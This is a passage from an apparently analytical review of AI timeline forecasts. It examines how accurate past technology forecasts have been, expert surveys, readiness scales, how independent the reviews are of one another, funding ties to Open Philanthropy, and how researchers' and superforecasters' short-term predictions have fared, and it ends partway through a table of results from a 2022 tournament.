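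The problem with leaving out probabilities is clearest for expensive precautions. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £10 billion of damage if AI progress accelerated sharply, but would be useless otherwise. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. It would therefore be worth buying at the AI forecasting experts' estimate of 20% in the pilot study, but not at the superforecasters' 8%. A minister who knows only that acceleration is plausible can't make this calculation. A minister given only the average of 14% would favour the safeguard without learning that the answer depends on which group to trust.

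Official reviewers could therefore publish such estimates separately and name the groups that gave them. The contributors would not have to agree on a forecast, and no single number would have the authority of 30 governments. Bengio and colleagues already do this for the pilot study, but not for the four scenarios they offer policymakers for planning.

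## Academic reviews of AI forecasting methods

Several groups of academics and technical specialists have asked which ways of forecasting technology deserve trust. Most of them work outside effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible with limited resources, which has close ties to Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Their work rarely produces a date for transformative AI, but it affects how much weight readers should give the surveys, trends and expert judgments in other reviews.

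### Scoring old forecasts

In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an American analytics firm, tested the accuracy of past technology forecasts. The Office of the US Secretary of Defense commissioned the study to get a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them against later evidence. Each forecast had to name a technology, an event and a time, so "robotics will become more important" would not have qualified.

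Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. In a related journal article, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) looked at nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when it would.

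Mullins's results seem to favour Cotra's compute model over surveys of researchers, since timeline reviewers want to know when transformative AI will arrive. But extrapolation works best when the trend measures what is being forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from chess. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Transformative AI has no comparable rating. Cotra could extrapolate the price of computation, but had to estimate from biology how much computation transformative AI would need. Mullins's results are a reason to trust the price extrapolation, but have little bearing on the biological estimate.

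Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out the same gap for language models. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors shrink, but in 2020 nobody understood what a given error implied for the tasks people care about. Performance on those tasks often improves in jumps. Epoch AI later tried to bridge this gap with its Direct Approach.

The experts' success at predicting whether something will happen is also hard to interpret. They may have scored well without much skill by choosing events that were likely anyway, and AGI is not such a safe prediction.

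Other results bear on whether timelines need correcting for bias. AI Impacts suspected that people who work on AGI expect it too soon. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts in general were as likely to predict events too late as too early, which is some evidence against routinely moving every date later. That evidence would be weaker if the comparison covered only events that had already happened, because it would leave out the most over-optimistic forecasts, whose events still haven't happened.

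Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than those about other technologies, and Fye and colleagues could not explain why. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* found a similar pattern in 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of eight other fields. However, a good record on computers may mostly reflect the steady improvement of chips. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested obtaining Mullins's data and separating AI from the rest of computing. The distinction matters because, as Muehlhauser's history shows, early AI researchers were badly wrong about human-level AI in the same decades that forecasts of computing power did well.

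The time horizon is probably the most serious problem for AI timelines. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call any forecast beyond five years "long-term", which covers most of the median dates in the timeline reviews. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's suggestion that about five years is the limit for geopolitical forecasts, but note that Moore's law was a good guide to progress in chips for nearly 50 years. How far ahead people can forecast seems to depend on the subject, and few people have studied this for AI.

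### What experts think of the methods

Gruetzemacher was at Auburn University, and the four co-authors were at universities in Berlin, Madrid, Oxford and Haifa. Their work belongs partly to academia and partly to the AI safety community. They name no funder in their acknowledgements but mention the AI Safety Research Program and thank Ozzie Gooen, who later questioned Epoch AI about financial markets.

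*Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* used a version of the Delphi technique to identify which questions and methods researchers on AI forecasting should prioritise. The RAND Corporation developed this technique of repeated questionnaires in the 1950s and 1960s to improve on ordinary expert panels, according to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010).

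Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part. In the first round, the participants wrote down the questions and methods they considered most important. The organisers merged the answers into a list and invited anonymous comments, but received only two minor ones. In the second round, 12 of the 15 rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. These are some of the average ratings for methods:

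| Method | Importance | Feasibility | People who rated importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining statistics and judgment | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
| Delphi | 3.69 | 4.29 | 7 |
| Aggregating expert opinion | 3.34 | 4.24 | 7 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 | 8 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 | 8 |
| *Average of all methods* | 3.64 | 3.88 | |

The ranking resembles Mullins's findings, but there were too few raters to establish much. Extrapolation beat the aggregation of expert opinion by 0.73 points, with a standard error of about 0.45, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The main attraction of a Delphi exercise is also missing, because participants rated each item only once and couldn't revise their ratings after seeing other people's.

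Participants gave prediction markets and tournaments low marks, even though five of the 15 were building forecasting platforms and had never published on AI forecasting. If self-interest had shaped the ratings, markets and tournaments would probably have scored well. Epoch AI's staff later took nearly the opposite view, giving Metaculus and Samotsvety 63% of the weight in their average of judgments.

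The participants rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, at 4.62. The question of how effective long-term forecasting of AI can be got 4.10 for importance but only 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest mark for any question. Finding a "minimum viable timeline", such as the date by which strong AI has a 10% chance of arriving, got 3.00 for importance, the joint lowest, and the participants disagreed about it more than about almost any other question. Karnofsky had used a very similar figure in 2016 to justify Open Philanthropy's work on AI, as a grant-maker can use a rough lower bound that researchers would find unsatisfying.

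Gruetzemacher and colleagues think surveys are probably more useful for short-range forecasts, or for finding out which areas of research matter, than for long-term timelines, though they don't reject forecasting dates altogether. Gruetzemacher had run a separate survey of AI practitioners in 2018, which AI Impacts' table lists with a median of 2074.

### A survey without a date

The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Francesca Rossi, led a panel of 24 researchers from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025. The panel covered 17 topics, including AGI, and surveyed 475 people in the AAAI community. About 67% of them worked in academia and 19% in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

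In the survey, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches to AI, but The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models. Russell, who contributed to the report, was among the sceptics. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* quotes him as saying that the vast investments in scaling, without comparable efforts to understand what was going on, had always seemed "misplaced".

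These answers are compatible with the median of 2047 in the 2023 ESPAI, and with much earlier or later dates, so the 76% is not a forecast that AGI is far away. A respondent could give current approaches a 20% chance of ever leading to AGI and still expect a new idea to produce it by 2035. Another could think that scaling will work, but only after 50 years of building data centres.

The AAAI survey's results matter for models that assume scaling is enough, such as Cotra's. If the majority of respondents are right that it isn't, the date from such a model is too early, unless researchers find the missing ideas before the required computation becomes available. Judging by Mullins's evidence, experts do relatively well on questions like this one, which ask whether something will work rather than when.

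There are two reasons to be cautious about the survey responses. First, academics rarely have the resources to train the largest models and often work on alternatives, so they may underrate scaling, just as company researchers may overrate it. Second, "current approaches" keep changing. Models that reason step by step were new while the panel was meeting, and by late 2026 companies had used a great deal of computation to train them by reinforcement learning. It isn't clear whether respondents would count that as scaling up the approaches of early 2025 or as one of the new ideas that were needed.

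AAAI's president asked an earlier panel, in 2008–2009, to consider the "nature and timing" of possible successes in AI.

### Readiness in place of arrival

Another way to avoid predicting a single date is to measure how mature each AI technology is. NASA developed technology readiness levels for planning space projects, and the European Union adapted them for research funding. Level 1 means that researchers have observed the basic principles, level 4 that the technology works in the laboratory, level 7 that someone has demonstrated a prototype in real conditions, and level 9 that the finished system has worked in actual use.

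*AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) applied this scale to AI. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published the study and employed Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Emilia Gómez. José Hernández-Orallo is a professor in Valencia with a second post at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He had commented on a draft of Gruetzemacher's agenda, and Gruetzemacher was on the study's panel of expert reviewers.

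A technology's readiness depends on how general it must be, so the paper defined several levels of generality for each technology and scored the readiness of each level using evidence from research and industry. Speech recognition for a few fixed commands had been at readiness level 9 since the 1980s, when it was used in a talking doll. Transcribing free speech in restricted settings was at levels 3 to 7, and understanding speech as well as a native speaker in any conditions was at levels 1 to 3.

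The resulting charts plot readiness against generality. If readiness falls only gently as generality increases, the fundamental ideas may already exist and progress could be smooth. A steep drop suggests that someone still has to make a discovery. This is a useful way to think about AGI because it separates whether AI works from how widely it works. But the slope depends on how one divides generality into levels. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one level into two or three can flatten a steep curve and so turn a pessimistic forecast into an optimistic one.

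The charts also don't show how fast each technology is advancing. In the second edition, Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, described the most general kind of virtual assistant as one that could discuss any topic, understand irony and anticipate what its user needed. They put it at levels 1 to 3, the same as in 2020, and gave the same score to reasoning and common sense in large multimodal models. Six months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and people were soon discussing almost any topic with it. ChatGPT didn't meet the whole description, but a reader who took "levels 1 to 3" to mean many years of laboratory work would still have been badly surprised. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had said that this level might be changing rapidly, and they admit that "we are still terribly bad at predicting" what will become a reality, even in the short term.

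*RAIL* (2026) combines three earlier scales, including this one, into a single scale meant to give more consistent scores. Its explicit rules let a person or a language model assign a level from a written description. One of the three earlier scales sets a project's overall readiness at its lowest score on any dimension, so a medical system with a mature algorithm but no legal access to patients' data would get a low score. Rules like these should reduce disagreement about a technology's current level, but they don't show how long it will take to reach the next one.

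### One date or several

The readiness charts stem from an objection to forecasting a single arrival date. In the first edition, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues called "human-level machine intelligence" a dubious term that researchers cannot properly evaluate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly think timelines lose much of their value because they predict abstract, poorly defined events. They would welcome separate timelines for many plausible scenarios, but doubt that anyone could produce them.

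In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. This version of the objection would hold even if AGI had a perfect definition. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, both Princeton computer scientists, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which Prospect contrasts with Kokotajlo's predictions.

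If they are right, a date for AGI is misleading in two ways. It implies that abilities will arrive together, when some may come years before others, and it is a poor guide to when society will feel the effects. The readiness charts address the first problem but not the second, because Martínez-Plumed and colleagues left out costs, regulation and public acceptance, which can stop a technology from selling even after it reaches level 9.

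However, people who have to plan still need probabilities, which a single date can't give them, and the objection mostly changes which ones they need. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2032 and, if it can, a 30% chance that most employers will have reorganised around it by 2035. The chance of both is 15%. A finance ministry worried about mass unemployment in 2035 should plan around a figure close to 15%. A police force worried about criminals using the same systems should plan around a figure closer to 50%, because criminals don't have to wait for employers to reorganise.

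The argument about slow organisations is itself a forecast, because it implies a long gap between capability and effect, and someone could put a probability on that gap. The gap may differ greatly between sectors. AI companies adopt their own systems faster than almost anyone else, so if the main worry is AI speeding up AI research, the date when it can do so still matters a great deal. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take that possibility seriously but don't assume it would lead to superintelligence.

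### Why timeline reviewers make little use of this work

Mullins's study, the Delphi exercise and the first readiness report all existed when Karnofsky wrote his overview in 2021, but none of them is among its nine sources. None is among Epoch AI's ten forecasts either, and its rules would have excluded them because they give no probabilities for the arrival of advanced AI. They examined how accurate forecasts had been, what researchers should study, and how mature existing AI systems were.

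The two groups did know of each other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite AI Impacts' list of surveys, Muehlhauser's studies of past forecasts, and a second report by Mullins, on long-term forecasts, which Open Philanthropy put on its website in 2018. Muehlhauser had turned to hardware trends in 2015 because of a finding like Mullins's.

Timeline reviewers could still use such findings when they set weights. Epoch AI's staff relied on their own judgment of how trustworthy each forecaster was, and a record of which methods had worked before would have given them a firmer basis. But Mullins could score only forecasts whose dates had passed and whose events someone could check. For AI, that means starting with near-term predictions from the same forecasters and models, such as when a system would reach a given benchmark score.

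## How independent the reviews are of one another

Several of the reviews reach similar dates, but how much they confirm one another depends on how much separate evidence they contain. If two reviewers have read the same survey and the same model, the second review adds little except the second reviewer's judgment.

### The chain of citation

The reviews build on one another, beginning with work by AI Impacts. Muehlhauser wrote that his 2015 review "leans heavily" on that work, and 23 of his 52 listed sources are AI Impacts pages. In 2021, Karnofsky used AI Impacts' 2016 survey and Muehlhauser's study of past forecasts. Epoch AI's 2023 review used AI Impacts' next survey, Karnofsky's forecast, and the models by Cotra and Davidson that Karnofsky had used.

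| Review | From AI Impacts | From Open Philanthropy's staff | From others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser, 2015–2016 | List of surveys, individual predictions, hardware prices | His own study of past forecasts | Müller and Bostrom's survey, Mullins's study of forecasts |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | 2016 survey | Cotra's model, Davidson's two reports, Roodman's growth model, Muehlhauser's study, the report on the brain's computation | Two philosophical essays |
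| Epoch AI, 2023 | 2022 survey | Cotra's model, Davidson's priors, Cotra's own forecast, Karnofsky's forecast | Metaculus, Samotsvety, three lesser-known models |
| Todd, 2025 | 2023 survey | None | Company leaders, Metaculus, superforecasters, Samotsvety |

Six of the nine pieces in Karnofsky's table came from his own organisation, Open Philanthropy. Of the other three, only the survey gives probabilities for advanced AI, and AI Impacts had received grants from Open Philanthropy by 2021. The official reports also draw on this body of work, since the British discussion paper cites Karnofsky and the 2026 international report relies on Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute.

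Cotra's model influences Epoch AI's review in several ways. It has half the weight among the models, and Cotra's personal forecast has 17% of the weight among the judgments. Grilo and Holm point out that Karnofsky, whose forecast is also among the judgments, had written that his best guesses were similar to the model's. When Epoch AI posted the review on the forum LessWrong, a reader added that Cotra and Karnofsky influenced each other heavily in conversation, and that Metaculus and Samotsvety had already taken the model into account. The model also depends on Cotra's opinions, because she chose the weights for its six guesses.

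Epoch AI avoids the worst double counting by never averaging model-based forecasts with judgment-based ones, but it doesn't correct for overlap among the judgment-based forecasts. A reader who commented on *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence* liked the separation but wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were.

Some of the same people also contributed to both earlier and later work on timelines. Paul Christiano published work on the subject with Grace at AI Impacts in 2015. Five years later, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study of image recognition to estimate how quickly algorithms improve, but she also mentioned an older study by Grace. She chose not to examine Grace's study in detail and instead reported Christiano's reading of it, according to a passage from her report quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*.

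Forecasters who work separately can still share an assumption. *Timelines to Transformative AI* stresses that many predictions depend on the scaling hypothesis. If more computation turns out not to be enough, those predictions will all be too early.

### Counting dependent sources

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, which gives statisticians a way to express how much such overlap matters.

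The simplest case has *n* equally accurate forecasts. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average forecast's error is then

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

The average of *m* independent forecasts of the same accuracy would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

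Five sources with a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent sources. If each source typically misses the true date by 15 years, the average of these five would typically miss by about 12 years, compared with about 7 if they were independent.

Adding more sources hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Correlation of errors | 5 sources | 10 sources | Any number of sources |
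|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | at most 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | at most 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | at most 1.1 |

These figures assume equal weights. Epoch AI weighted its five judgments unequally, so with a correlation of 0.6 they would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent sources.

A less accurate source can add nothing to a more accurate one. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines how much an additional expert contributes when that expert is correlated with the existing ones. For example, if a second forecaster's typical error is twice as large as the first's, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the second forecaster is exactly zero. Someone who has read Cotra's report and adjusted its dates by gut feeling might be in this position.

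Nobody has measured ρ for AI timelines, so the 0.6 is only an illustration. ρ is the correlation between forecasters' errors, and nobody can calculate those errors until transformative AI arrives. One could estimate ρ from the same forecasters' answers to many short-range questions about AI, but it might differ for long-range ones. The formula still shows that the count of independent sources falls quickly even at moderate correlations. If the errors of five reviews are at all closely related, the reviews amount to two or three independent sources at most.

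### Who pays for the reviews

Reviews that share evidence amount to fewer independent sources, but sharing evidence is no reason to expect their dates to be too early rather than too late. A shared funder might push the dates in one direction. If every forecaster gave a date ten years too early to please the same funder, the average would be ten years too early no matter how many forecasters there were.

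Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki) has funded three organisations that published reviews: AI Impacts, Epoch AI and 80,000 Hours. It has also funded Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, which supply forecasts to the reviewers. The amounts below come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages and from Epoch AI's *Our funding*. Some of the dates come from pages such as *Metaculus — Platform Development* and *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money.

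| Organisation | Main grants | Total of listed grants |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | $32,000 (December 2016), $100,000 (2018), $50,000 (2020), $364,893 (June 2022), $345,000 for the expert survey (after June 2022), $620,000 (2023) | $1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | $1.96 million (June 2022), $6.9 million (April 2023), $4.1 million (April 2024), $8.5 million (April 2025), $22.7 million (October 2026) | $47.8 million |
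| Metaculus | $5.5 million (May 2022), $3 million (April 2023), $2.75 million (April 2024) | $11.9 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $6.3 million (December 2022), $10.1 million (February 2025) | at least $17.7 million |
| 80,000 Hours | $4.25 million and $2.4 million (October 2023), $6.6 million (October 2024), $2.7 million (2025) | at least $16 million |

The totals include smaller grants. The date of Epoch AI's $4.1 million grant is uncertain, because Epoch AI gives it as April 2024 and Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives it as February 2025.

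These five organisations have received at least $95 million between them. Epoch AI's dependence on the funder is the most visible, since Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI's page gives an amount. It also does paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Before taking on a partner, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

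The totals exaggerate how much money was involved when the reviews appeared. Muehlhauser wrote the first version of his review more than a year before Open Philanthropy's earliest listed grant to AI Impacts, so he wasn't relying on a grantee then. Epoch AI had received only the $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy when it published its review in January 2023, but it lists no other donation from before 2023. Its staff were scoring work from the organisation that had provided nearly all of their known funding, and they gave Cotra's and Davidson's models 78% of the weight assigned to models. They may have thought these were the best models, since the alternatives were few and much less developed, but a reader can't tell from the weights alone.

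The potential conflict is less direct for Todd's review. Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours — General Support (October 2024)* records a $6.6 million grant five months before the review appeared, but Todd didn't use any forecast by Open Philanthropy's staff. Three of the five groups were still linked to Open Philanthropy's grants. It funded the AI Impacts survey and Metaculus, and in the year before the superforecasters' tournament it supported the planning work of Philip Tetlock, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief scientist.

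It would be hard to assemble a review without such links. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy and $30 million from Macroscopic, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. So many organisations in the field have a grant from Coefficient Giving that having one is weak evidence about any of them in particular. For the same reason, if the funder does distort forecasts, few non-profits in the field would be unaffected.

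Grant pages don't record every funding link. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* searched Open Philanthropy's grants and concluded that it had probably not paid for a set of AI forecasts commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt, who advised Karnofsky in 2016. Steinhardt replied that it had paid for them. He thought the search had missed the payment because the money went directly to Hypermind, the company that ran the forecasting.

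A funder can also affect forecasts by influencing who makes them, without changing anyone's mind. An organisation that takes seriously the possibility that transformative AI will arrive soon will tend to fund people who do too, which lets them work on timelines full-time. People who think the subject is silly are unlikely to apply. Even if each forecaster is honest, the group may give earlier dates than a broader group would.

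### The charge of an echo chamber

The reader who pointed out the overlap in Epoch AI's review saw "a severe echo chamber effect" in most of the forecasts, and so gave much more weight to outside views such as Davidson's priors.

Davidson also worked for Open Philanthropy, so this remedy addresses shared evidence rather than shared funding. It is reasonable because Davidson's method relies mainly on the history of research efforts, and its probabilities are far lower than those of Cotra's model. Two colleagues can therefore provide fairly independent evidence. Metaculus forecasters, who don't work for Open Philanthropy, may provide evidence that is less independent if they have all read Cotra.

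Karnofsky answered this worry by pointing to his organisation's outside reviewers, some of whom were well outside its circle. Four of the eight reviewers of Davidson's growth report, for example, held ordinary university posts at Northwestern, Houston, North Carolina and Warsaw. The other four were affiliated with the Global Priorities Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Centre for the Governance of AI, which are much closer to effective altruism.

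Reviewers can catch mistakes, but they add another source only if they make forecasts of their own. The reviewers of Cotra's model mostly judged whether its reasoning held up, so even unanimous approval would not have added a second model.

AI Impacts and Epoch AI published their data and weights, so an outsider can redo the calculations with other weights or leave out every source with a link to the funder. But this doesn't make the sources more independent of one another. Removing Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees from Epoch AI's judgments leaves only Samotsvety, which prepared its forecast at Epoch AI's request.

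Disagreement within the network is some evidence that it isn't an echo chamber. In 2017, Toby Ord asked eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he gives their medians as 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The 55-year range suggests that the institute had no official view, but five of the eight medians fall between 2032 and 2035. Hiding the curves stopped people from copying during the exercise, but the participants had worked together and may already have influenced one another.

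### Three medians from one framework

The best-known disagreement is between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. In *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue from 2023, they estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could then do fully remotely. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063.

Kokotajlo and Cotra both used compute models like Cotra's 2020 model. Kokotajlo's estimate of the computation required was a few powers of ten lower than Cotra's, mainly because he thought nearly all the training could use short tasks. He suggested 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, plus perhaps 100 million examples of tasks lasting a million seconds, or about 12 days. Cotra had come to agree that training mostly on short tasks was the most likely route, but she expected it to require more work and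 larger models, because AI systems were still poor at learning from examples within a conversation and unusual inputs could easily make them fail.

Kokotajlo and Cotra also disagreed about whether transformative AI would arrive before growth in computation slowed. For a few years, companies could train larger models by buying more of the available chips. After that, the chip industry itself would have to expand, which is slower. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before this slowdown, and Cotra thought it would more likely arrive afterwards.

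Erdil's median was much later because he was less sure of the framework. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's later model, which extends Cotra's, had captured all or most of what mattered. He would have roughly agreed with Cotra about remote jobs if he had fully accepted the model. But he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected AGI to take much longer if the model was wrong in some important way.

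Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and Erdil worked at Epoch AI, which depended on Open Philanthropy's grants, but their median forecasts were 27 years apart. This is good evidence that the funder doesn't impose a view. It is much weaker evidence that the three forecasts are independent, because Cotra, Erdil and Kokotajlo were all mainly deciding how to use one framework and how far to trust it. In 2020 Kokotajlo considered about half a dozen other approaches, including surveys of AI scientists, economic growth, stock markets and Davidson's priors, but put little weight on them.

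Forecasts can differ widely and still have correlated errors. All three forecasters said they would expect transformative AI sooner if AI systems became much better at transferring skills between tasks, such as from one kind of video game to another. If they have all misjudged how soon that will happen, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. The 36-year spread is a reason to use a wide range of dates, but the three forecasts still share one framework.

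### The complaint that the dates were too late

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had expected AI too late and underestimated its dangers, and that funding decisions had depended on these views. People who suspect an echo chamber usually have the opposite worry, that its members expect AI too soon.

Yudkowsky's main example was Cotra's 2020 median estimate that transformative AI was 30 years away. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had told him in person that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on the outlook represented by Cotra's report and one by Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of disaster from AI at about 5%. He thought the staff were earnest but had failed to keep their beliefs free of "what plays well with our funders and friends", and hadn't realised how hard that was.

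Several people replied that Cotra's median didn't represent the network. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that in 2017 many people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. He had the impression that people around the organisation generally expected it sooner than Cotra did in her report. Ord offered the results of his exercise as evidence about Oxford. But a researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy accepted a 30-year median and a 10% risk of ruin as a fair summary of the organisation's position in about 2020.

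Karnofsky and others also disputed that the median had determined the grants. Karnofsky said that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time on what Open Philanthropy should do if AI was ten, five or three years away. He had considered a 10–50% chance by 2036 plenty to justify urgent action. This matches the reasoning he published in 2016. Another commenter believed that most AI safety funding had targeted scenarios with earlier AI and higher risk than Yudkowsky described.

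Yudkowsky had said in advance that such concessions would not satisfy him. He compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces, just as others are getting people to the lifeboats, that the ship has a 10% chance of taking on enough water to sink within a week. The comparison assumes that the ship was visibly sinking, which is what the two sides disagreed about. But it does point to a harm that Karnofsky's answer leaves out, since a respected funder that publishes a late median may reassure the public even if it spends its own money on the early scenarios.

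The last dispute was over whether grantees told their funder, Open Philanthropy, what it wanted to hear. The researcher from the funded centre recalled asking someone there for an opinion, which the person withheld so that grantees wouldn't adapt to it. Yudkowsky thought grantees knew what the funder believed anyway, and pointed to how little progress the superforecasters had predicted. A commenter objected that the superforecasters had predicted much less progress than Open Philanthropy's own staff. Cotra's model had projected a $1 billion training run in 2025, while the superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run to cost only $100 million even in 2030. If they had been trying to agree with the funder, they would have predicted faster progress.

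Yudkowsky answered that the funder might secretly have wanted this kind of disagreement, though he also moved somewhat towards thinking the superforecasters had been honestly wrong. Open Philanthropy later awarded the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its write-up of the tournament. The award fits Yudkowsky's suspicion, but it also fits a funder that values being contradicted. The commenter pointed out that it was equally plausible that the funder wanted forecasts more extreme than its own. If agreement and disagreement both count as signs of influence, the forecasts can't show whether the funder influenced them.

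The two complaints suggest opposite corrections, so a reader can't simply move every date earlier or later to allow for the funder. A more direct test would be to ask the same questions of otherwise similar people with and without links to the funder. The AI Impacts survey is a rough check, because AI Impacts invited researchers regardless of their views on timelines. Their 2023 median of 2047 is close to the 2045 that Epoch AI got mostly from Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees and from Samotsvety. This is some evidence against a large bias in either direction, but only for the question about tasks, since the researchers gave a far later date for occupations.

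## How the forecasts behind the reviews have fared

It is too early to score a forecast that transformative AI will arrive in 2045, but the researchers, superforecasters and platforms whose forecasts the reviews use have also made shorter-term predictions, and many of those can now be scored. They predicted, for example, when AI would write a school essay and how much the largest training run would cost.

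### The researchers' milestones

In the 2016 ESPAI survey, 352 researchers gave forecasts for 32 narrow tasks as well as for human-level AI. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six tasks that AI had done sooner than expected, and six that it had done late or still couldn't do after the date had passed. The dates in his table put eight tasks in the second group, but three of those were late by a year or less. On either count, the forecasts had no strong bias towards dates that were too early or too late. Only one task, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, was still undone at the date by which the researchers had been 90% sure AI would do it.

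The 2022 respondents did far worse on the same tasks. AI had done nine of them by the time Alexander graded the answers, all before the median date. For each of eight, the respondents had given less than a 10% chance of it happening so early. Some had happened before the survey. The program Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. That was arguably a trick question, since people don't expect a survey about the future to ask about the past. But ChatGPT was the first system to do five of the other tasks, about three months after the survey closed, and the respondents had expected those to take 4 to 10 years.

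Simple Python code is a similar case. Alexander says AI could first write a program for quicksort, a standard sorting method, in 2021. The 2022 survey's combined answer was 2027, or 2025 in the version of the question that Alexander used. Respondents to the 2023 survey still said 2025, although ChatGPT had already been writing such code for almost a year when they answered.

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a wait that sounds reasonable and give much the same answer whenever someone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for a typical task moved three years later, halfway between no change, which a fixed date would produce, and the six years that a fixed wait would produce. If people always say "in about six years", how accurate they look depends on which survey is checked. The 2022 respondents also predicted the order of events poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1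 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to do the tasks and the actual order.

The good result for 2016 may therefore be partly due to luck. It also mainly covers tasks that respondents expected AI to do soon. They did not expect AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals until 2066, but it has now done so, about 40 years early.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biological weapons, nuclear war and other dangers. The participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams and writing out their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. For questions about the distant future, they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.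 Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

The two groups disagreed most about AI. These are their median forecasts, from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*:

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
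| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 21% | 46% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |

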